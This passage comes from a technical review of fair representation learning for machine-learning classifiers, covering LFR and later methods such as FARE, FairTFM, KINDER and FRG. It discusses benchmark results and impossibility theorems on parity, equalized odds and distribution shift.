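LFR's reconstruction term is meant to prevent this, but many later methods set its weight to zero. Pouget and colleagues built a benchmark, TransFair, to show the drawbacks of doing so. It has two datasets, each with one training task and four new tasks. One covers 183,896 working people in California, with sex as S, and the other contains 218,415 health records, with age over 60 as S. The new tasks had to differ in how often their labels agree with those of the training task, and at least one had to agree only about half the time, as unrelated labels would. Each task also had to be neither too easy nor too hard, and a classifier with no fairness correction had to show a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5.

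| Task | Agreement with training task | Parity gap, uncorrected | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy of majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California: income above $50,000 (training)** | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% | 64.2% |
| Earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% | 54.7% |
| Travel time to work | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% | 59.5% |
| Weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% | 73.0% |
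| **Health: Charlson illness index above zero (training)** | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% | 68.0% |
| Condition METAB3 | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% | 65.1% |
| Condition NEUMENT | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Condition ARTHSPIN | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% | 67.9% |
| Condition MSC2a3 | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% | 61.9% |

They then tested five recent methods, training a small neural network on each encoding for each task. One of the methods, sIPM-LFR, dates from 2022 and is not the 2013 algorithm. All five did reasonably well on tasks close to the training task, such as earnings and METAB3, and clearly worse on distant ones, such as weeks worked and MSC2a3. On the health data, some supposedly fair encodings led to larger parity gaps than the raw data. When the researchers trained one of the methods, FARE, directly on each new task, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness every time, so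 the distant tasks were not simply harder.

The ranking of methods changed too. FARE seemed best on the training tasks, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on several others. When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE with a reconstruction loss instead of the training task, it improved considerably on tasks distant from that task and got worse on close ones. The same change helped two other methods only a little, and it didn't make their encodings useful for MSC2a3. A reconstruction term like LFR's therefore helps with reuse but doesn't ensure it. The benchmark covers only two datasets, one definition of fairness and one kind of downstream classifier.

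### The original as a baseline

"Learning Fair Representations" won ICML's Test-of-Time Award in 2023, ten years after the conference published it. The programme chairs chose it from three well-cited papers of 2013. They credited it with an influential role in creating the field of machine learning and fairness, and with introducing a broader community to group and individual fairness. They also said it had shaped which problems researchers tackle and how they assess their tools, and that the field was becoming more important as generative AI spread.

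Researchers now use the original algorithm mainly as a baseline, an older method to compare new ones against. The baselines called "LFR" differ in how many prototypes they use. The 2013 experiments used 10 to 30, Louizos and colleagues used 50, and Edwards and Storkey tried between 5 and 50.

Implementations also treat S differently. In the 2013 model, S only selects the feature weights. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) used AIF360's version of the objective, which appends S to the features as an extra column, so S directly enters a person's distance to every prototype. If the reconstruction loss covers that column, it also rewards the encoder for keeping the information that $L_z$ is supposed to remove.

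Matsui Smola and Smola compared this LFR with an adversarial encoder and a variational one. For each encoder, they searched for the best decision rules under fairness limits and measured the rules' signal, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. On Adult, LFR at its best setting kept 97.8% of the signal available from the original features, while the adversarial encoder kept 95.2% and the variational one 93.1%. On Californian census data, LFR kept 97.7% and the others kept almost all of it. The prototypes therefore lose little that matters for the task they are trained on, even though they describe people coarsely. These results are not evidence that any of the encoders hid group membership, because the decision rules could use it directly.

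In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026), Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues compared LFR with a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples, with no further training. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as S, and an adversary tried to recover it from the network's internal encoding. A user can later mark any column as protected and get an encoding that hides it.

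The comparison used ACSIncome, a set of census records, to predict whether workers in Alabama earned more than $50,000. The researchers used gender, race and age in turn as S. They trained three classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees) on the raw features, on FairTFM's encodings and on the output of two Fairlearn tools, LFR and Correlation Remover. Correlation Remover subtracts linear dependence on S. They used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over three runs.

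Kenfack and colleagues compared the two methods using XGBoost as the classifier and gender as the sensitive attribute. For every balance of accuracy and fairness that LFR achieved, FairTFM offered one at least as good on both. They report a similar trend for the other attributes and classifiers. FairTFM also produces its encodings in a single pass, while LFR must be refitted for each task.

The study's design may have put LFR at a disadvantage. Kenfack and colleagues varied its trade-off parameter only from 0.01 to 1, with the finest steps below 0.1. If this parameter is the weight on the fairness loss, they tested most finely where it has the least effect, and Zemel and colleagues had tried weights up to 10. They also define a fair representation as independent of S among people with the same outcome, which corresponds to equalized odds, while LFR aims at parity. Their result is better evidence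 against LFR as they ran it than against a carefully tuned version.

### Erasing the group from existing embeddings

Many systems now start from a large pretrained network, which represents a text, an image or a record as a vector called an embedding. Instead of training a new encoder, researchers can try to remove information about group membership from these embeddings. A recent example is *KINDER*, which Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues published in November 2026.

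KINDER first turns each embedding $z$ into a longer vector $\Phi(z)$ of randomly chosen cosine functions, which can capture nonlinear patterns. It then averages these vectors within each group. The authors call the averages "prototypes", but unlike LFR's they summarise real members of a group. Finally, it finds the directions $Q$ along which the averages differ and removes them:

$$R=(I-QQ^{\top})\,\Phi(z).$$

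With two groups, the only such direction is the line between their averages. The method needs group labels to find $Q$, but it can then clean a new person's embedding without knowing their group, which LFR cannot do.

In its simplest form, KINDER makes only the groups' average vectors equal, much as LFR does when $L_z=0$. It therefore has the same weakness against nonlinear classifiers. Optional steps also remove differences in covariance and higher-order statistics. Mogharabin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on which statistics the user chooses to equalise.

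KINDER was compared with other erasure methods, but not with LFR. On Moji, a text classification dataset, it reduced the largest gap between groups' true-positive rates from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. On biographies labelled by occupation, it reduced the gap from 47.3 to 41.5 points, and accuracy rose by one point.

KINDER's cleaned embeddings worked less well with a new classifier. On hospital records, KINDER reached 92.0% accuracy and cut the gap between racial groups from 23.2 to 15.4 points when the researchers trained it together with the network's own prediction layers. When they used a new linear classifier on the cleaned embeddings, as an outside vendor might, accuracy dropped to 80.6% and the gap was 22.5 points, almost as large as before the erasure.

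## Can a representation guarantee that every later classifier is fair?

According to Zemel and colleagues, a regulator could build a representation once, and any classifier trained on it would then be fair. For this to work, no classifier a vendor might train must be able to infer an applicant's group from the representation, even when the applicants or the task change. The representation also has to keep enough information for vendors to use. Later theorems and experiments cast doubt on all of this, though some of the theorems prove less than their papers suggest.

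### Does the representation hide the group?

Most papers check whether Z hides S by training one or two classifiers to predict S from Z. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues ran a much larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024). They tested eight methods, including LFR, on six datasets: Adult, German credit, the COMPAS court records, a bank's marketing records, and census records from Alaska and from Hawaii. They fitted about 225,000 models, varying the weight on fairness from 0 to 1. They then used automated machine learning (AutoML), software that searches for the best classifier and settings, to make about 110,000 attempts to predict S from the representations.

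With four of the methods, AutoML did little better than guessing once the fairness weight was high. Two were variational autoencoders, which add noise. The other two used quantized representations, which round numbers coarsely. Only one of these also drew its values at random, so rounding without noise seems to be enough.

The other four methods were LFR, an adversarial encoder, a network with an MMD penalty and a normalizing flow (a kind of reversible network). All four are deterministic and produce continuous values. AutoML predicted S from their representations well above chance at many or all settings. The researchers used the AIF360 version of LFR and found that its output is continuous and doesn't vary between runs. They did not test a version in which the regulator passes on one randomly drawn prototype, which would be both random and discrete.

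An audit of decisions would have missed these leaks. All eight methods offered similar trade-offs between accuracy and parity, and the adversarial encoder led to fair decisions on COMPAS while its representation still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when S and the outcome are correlated, a weak classifier can look fair just because it is weak. However, they tuned each method for accuracy with the fairness weight at zero and kept those settings as they raised the weight, so a regulator, who would tune for concealment, might hide S better.

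They also offer a theorem to explain the leaks. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a constant $b$ and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to each resulting number:

$$Z=\sigma(AX+b).$$

Common activations such as tanh and the sigmoid are one-to-one. Cerrato and colleagues argue that the whole layer is then one-to-one too, so Z determines X exactly and the mutual information with S is unchanged: $I(Z;S)=I(X;S)$. If so, training could not remove any information about S.

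But a one-to-one $\sigma$ does not make the layer one-to-one. Cerrato and colleagues write that different inputs always get different representations, even if Z has fewer dimensions than X. Any matrix $A$ that reduces the number of dimensions, however, merges some possible inputs. For example, $A=(1\;\;1)$ adds two attributes, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, and no activation function can separate them again. If the first attribute reveals the group S and the second is independent of both S and the first attribute, $A=(0\;\;1)$ removes all information about S.

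For a finite list of people, the claim is nearly right for another reason. If a computer stored numbers with unlimited precision, a matrix with random weights would almost surely give every distinct record a different value. But an encoder trained to hide S isn't random, so the theorem doesn't show that hiding S is impossible. It suggests that training may bring the groups' records very close together without merging them, leaving small differences that a good classifier can find.

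The theorem doesn't cover LFR either, because LFR's softmax combines all the distances instead of acting on each number separately. Nor does it cover ReLU, an activation that turns every negative number into zero, but a ReLU version of the adversarial encoder still did not consistently remove the information. The experiments are therefore better evidence of leakage than the theorem.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, no finite list of comparisons between group averages can certify that two groups have the same distribution. If the groups pass every comparison on the list but their distributions still differ, some other comparison will show the difference. They call this the Pokémon theorem. In one experiment, they matched the groups so that every attribute had the same average in both, and a test based on MMD could still tell the groups apart on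 all three datasets.

LFR's parity term, $L_z$, compares the two groups' average probability of assignment to each of the K prototypes. If these averages are equal, a prototype sampled from the probabilities has the same distribution in both groups, because it has only K possible values. The distributions of the probability vectors themselves can still differ in many ways, as the four-person example showed.

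### What does parity cost?

If the representation hides the group perfectly, every classifier that uses it satisfies parity. If the base rates also differ between groups, every such classifier must make some mistakes. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on these mistakes in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019).

Let the groups' base rates be $p_0$ and $p_1$, their error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$, and their shared rate of positive decisions $r$. Within a group, the share of positive decisions can differ from the share of positive outcomes only if some decisions are wrong. So $e_0\ge|p_0-r|$ and $e_1\ge|p_1-r|$, and

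$$e_0+e_1\ \ge\ |p_0-r|+|r-p_1|\ \ge\ |p_0-p_1|.$$

The last step holds because going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by way of $r$ is never shorter than going directly.

For example, suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan, and a lender accepts 40% of each. Out of every 100 people, the lender must reject at least 10 in the first group who would repay and accept at least 10 in the second who would not. The error rates are therefore at least 0.1 each, and they add up to at least 0.2, the gap between the base rates. A lender that knew exactly who would repay could keep its errors to this minimum and decide correctly for 90% of each group.

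On Adult, the base-rate gap is 0.199, so under parity at least one sex must have an error rate of about 0.1 or more. The overall error rate can be lower because women make up only about a third of the data. A lender with perfect knowledge could make all its errors on women and misclassify about 6 or 7% of people.

If parity holds only approximately, the minimum falls by the size of the parity gap. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on Adult against an adversary, with increasing weight on the adversary's loss. In their version of the data the base-rate gap is 0.197, which gives the minimums in the last column:

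| Weight on adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Minimum sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

The network made far more errors than the minimum even with no adversary, because income is hard to predict from these records. An adversary weight of 5 removed 83% of the parity gap and added only 0.02 to the sum of the errors. Raising the weight to 50 added another 0.065 and barely improved parity. The theorem compares parity with perfect prediction, which no vendor has, so it is of little use for estimating how much accuracy a real vendor would lose.

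"Error" here also means disagreement with the recorded outcome. If the records are past hiring decisions and those were biased, some of the predictions counted as errors correct biased decisions.

Zhao and Gordon also show that hiding the group limits the difference between the groups' error rates, provided that the outcomes contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. On the Adult dataset, this difference fell only from 0.115 with no adversary to 0.112 with the adversary at its highest weight.

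### New populations and new tasks

So far, we have assumed that the vendor's applicants come from the same population as the regulator's data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) that without this assumption, no useful representation can guarantee fairness, not even parity between groups. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which it accepts everyone in one group and rejects everyone in the other.

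Smaller shifts can also make a classifier unfair. Suppose Z has two possible values, 60% of each group have the first one, and a bank accepts everybody who has it. The bank then opens a new branch, where 80% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other have the first value. With the same encoder and classifier, the groups' acceptance rates now differ by 40 percentage points. The gap can't grow by more than the sum of the changes in the two groups' acceptance rates (here 20 points each), so a small shift does limited harm. The theorem covers the worst case, and a regulator can't use it to estimate how large the shifts will be in practice.

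Lechner and colleagues give a less convincing example of their own. The regulator's training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a local bank branch has 80 and 37 loan applicants. They argue that fairness depends on the branch's ratio of 80 to 37, which the regulator can't know in advance. But parity, by their own formal definition, compares acceptance rates within each group, so the sizes of the groups don't matter. If 60% of each group's applicants still have the first value, the branch accepts 48 of the 80 and about 22 of the 37, which is parity. What breaks parity is a change in which members of a group apply. (With so few applicants, a gap of ten points could easily arise by chance.)

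Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it depends on the true outcome, which changes from task to task. In the earlier example, 50% of one group and 30% of the other would repay a loan. Suppose that 40% of each group will make an insurance claim, regardless of whether they would repay. If the representation allows a lender to predict repayment perfectly, an insurer can use the same classifier to "predict" claims. Among people who go on to claim, it gives a positive prediction to 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, which violates equalized odds.

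Lechner and colleagues prove a general version for two tasks on the same population. If the tasks have different outcomes for some people, and base rates differ between groups on at least one task, no representation can both allow perfect prediction on each task and ensure that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on each. The theorem as stated needs an exception for tasks that are exact opposites, such as predicting repayment and predicting default. In that case, the regulator can release only the correct answer, and any classifier that uses it has the same error rates in both groups.

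The insurer in this example is either malicious or incompetent. An insurer that predicted claims perfectly would satisfy equalized odds, because it would make no errors. The goal of "Learning Fair Representations" was a guarantee that held for every possible vendor. Lechner and colleagues' result rules out that guarantee, but an accurate vendor could still make fair decisions.

For some definitions of fairness, a guarantee is impossible even on a single task. Predictive rate parity requires that, among people who receive the same decision, the share with a positive outcome is the same in both groups. Whatever the representation, a vendor can accept everybody. Each group's share is then its base rate, so parity fails if the base rates differ.

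A vendor might also combine two representations. Suppose a regulator releases a random bit for each person for one task. For another task, it releases the same bit for women and the opposite bit for men. Neither bit alone reveals anyone's sex, but the two together do, because they match only for women. Lechner and colleagues use a similar construction to show that two features can each be perfectly fair even when the pair is as unfair as possible. A regulator that serves several vendors would have to test all its representations together.

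### Parity and equalized odds together

Even for one known task and a fixed population, a representation cannot satisfy both parity and equalized odds if the base rates differ, unless it is useless for the task. This is another theorem from Matsui Smola and Smola, and the proof is short. Let $P_1(z)$ be the probability of encoding $z$ among people with a positive outcome, and $P_0(z)$ the probability among people with a negative one. Equalized odds for every classifier means that these are the same in both groups. Each group is a mixture of the two kinds of people, in proportion to its base rate, so the difference between groups $a$ and $b$ is

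$$P_a(z)-P_b(z)=(p_a-p_b)\,\bigl(P_1(z)-P_0(z)\bigr).$$

Parity makes the left side zero. Since $p_a\ne p_b$, $P_1$ must equal $P_0$, so the encoding is equally likely whether a person's outcome is positive or negative.

Suppose the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. It accepts 50% of the first group and 38% of the second. This gap of 0.12 is the difference in base rates (0.2) times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates (0.6). Under equalized odds, the gap closes only if the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, which means the classifier's decisions carry no information about the true label.

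Matsui Smola and Smola say that this "closes the door on fair feature learning as usually posed". That is too strong for LFR, which aims for parity, not equalized odds. The lender that accepts 40% of each group satisfies parity and classifies 90% of people correctly. It violates equalized odds because, among people who would repay, it accepts 80% in one group and 100% in the other.

They also show how much signal is possible when fairness is only approximate. For yes-or-no decisions,

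$$|\mathrm{TPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}_g|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|p_a-p_b|}$$

in each group $g$. TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, $\varepsilon$ is the parity gap, and $\rho$ is the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR between the groups. On Adult, the best rule with a simple cut-off has a signal of 0.633 in the group that is harder to predict. To keep all of it, a vendor has to accept $\varepsilon+\rho$ of at least 0.126.

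A regulator can reach this limit, up to a point, by taking features that satisfy equalized odds and replacing them with a constant for a random share of people. In the example above, rejecting a random half of the applicants halves the signal to 0.3 and the parity gap to 0.06, but those applicants would probably consider it unfair to be rejected regardless of their features.

Matsui Smola and Smola compared LFR and their two other encoders with this bound at many fairness weights, using a logistic regression fitted to each set of features. No result exceeded the bound. They point out that this is not evidence for the theorem, because the bound holds algebraically for any dataset. More informatively, most results fell well below the bound, so these encoders, with this classifier, lost more signal than fairness required. Rules that set a separate, randomized cut-off for each group came much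 closer to the bound. But applying these rules requires knowing each person's group, and they must be fitted to each task, so they can't replace a representation that a regulator gives to vendors it doesn't trust.

### Guarantees for a fixed population

If the population stays the same, a regulator can still try to limit the parity gap of every later classifier. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called FRG. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap, $\varepsilon$, and an acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$. The encoder FRG releases should then have a probability of at most $\delta$ of allowing a gap larger than $\varepsilon$.

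In the experiments, FRG used 90% of the training data to train a variational encoder and an adversary that predicts S from the encoder's output. It then ran the adversary on the remaining 10% and calculated a confidence interval for the gap between the groups in the adversary's predictions. As with LAFTR, no vendor's classifier can have a larger gap than the best possible adversary. FRG releases the encoder if the whole interval is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". It doesn't test a second encoder on the same held-out data, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

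Luo and colleagues ran FRG 20 times at each setting on Adult, Heritage Health and Californian census data, with $\delta=0.1$. It kept the gap within the chosen limit at least 90% of the time, including when the later task was to predict S itself, and it found a solution at least 90% of the time. Several earlier methods, including LAFTR, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Twenty runs is a small sample, though, and a method that failed 20% of the time would have two or fewer failures in about one in five sets of 20 runs.

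FARE, a 2023 method, also gives high-confidence limits on how unfair any later classifier can be. It does this by restricting the representation to a finite set of values, but Luo and colleagues found that its limits were often several times larger than the gap they wanted.

Strict fairness guarantees can leave vendors with very little information for making predictions. On the Adult dataset, with a maximum gap of 0.035 and 99% confidence, classifiers trained on FRG's encodings had an average AUC of 0.59. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

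The guarantee also requires that the data be independent draws from one population and that the held-out sample be large enough for the t-test that produces the confidence interval. Most importantly, the adversary must be the best possible, but in practice it is another trained network. If a vendor finds a better way to predict S, the true gap may exceed the certified one. AutoML's success against other encoders makes this a real concern.

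An earlier version of FRG, presented in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023), avoided the adversary by using an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S. The 2025 paper reports that this bound is so loose that the resulting encodings are of little practical use. The 2023 paper also assumes that all later tasks share the same joint distribution of X and S, and the 2025 paper leaves changes in that distribution to future work. FRG's guarantee can therefore cover a vendor who predicts a new outcome for the same population, but not the bank's new branch, where different people apply.
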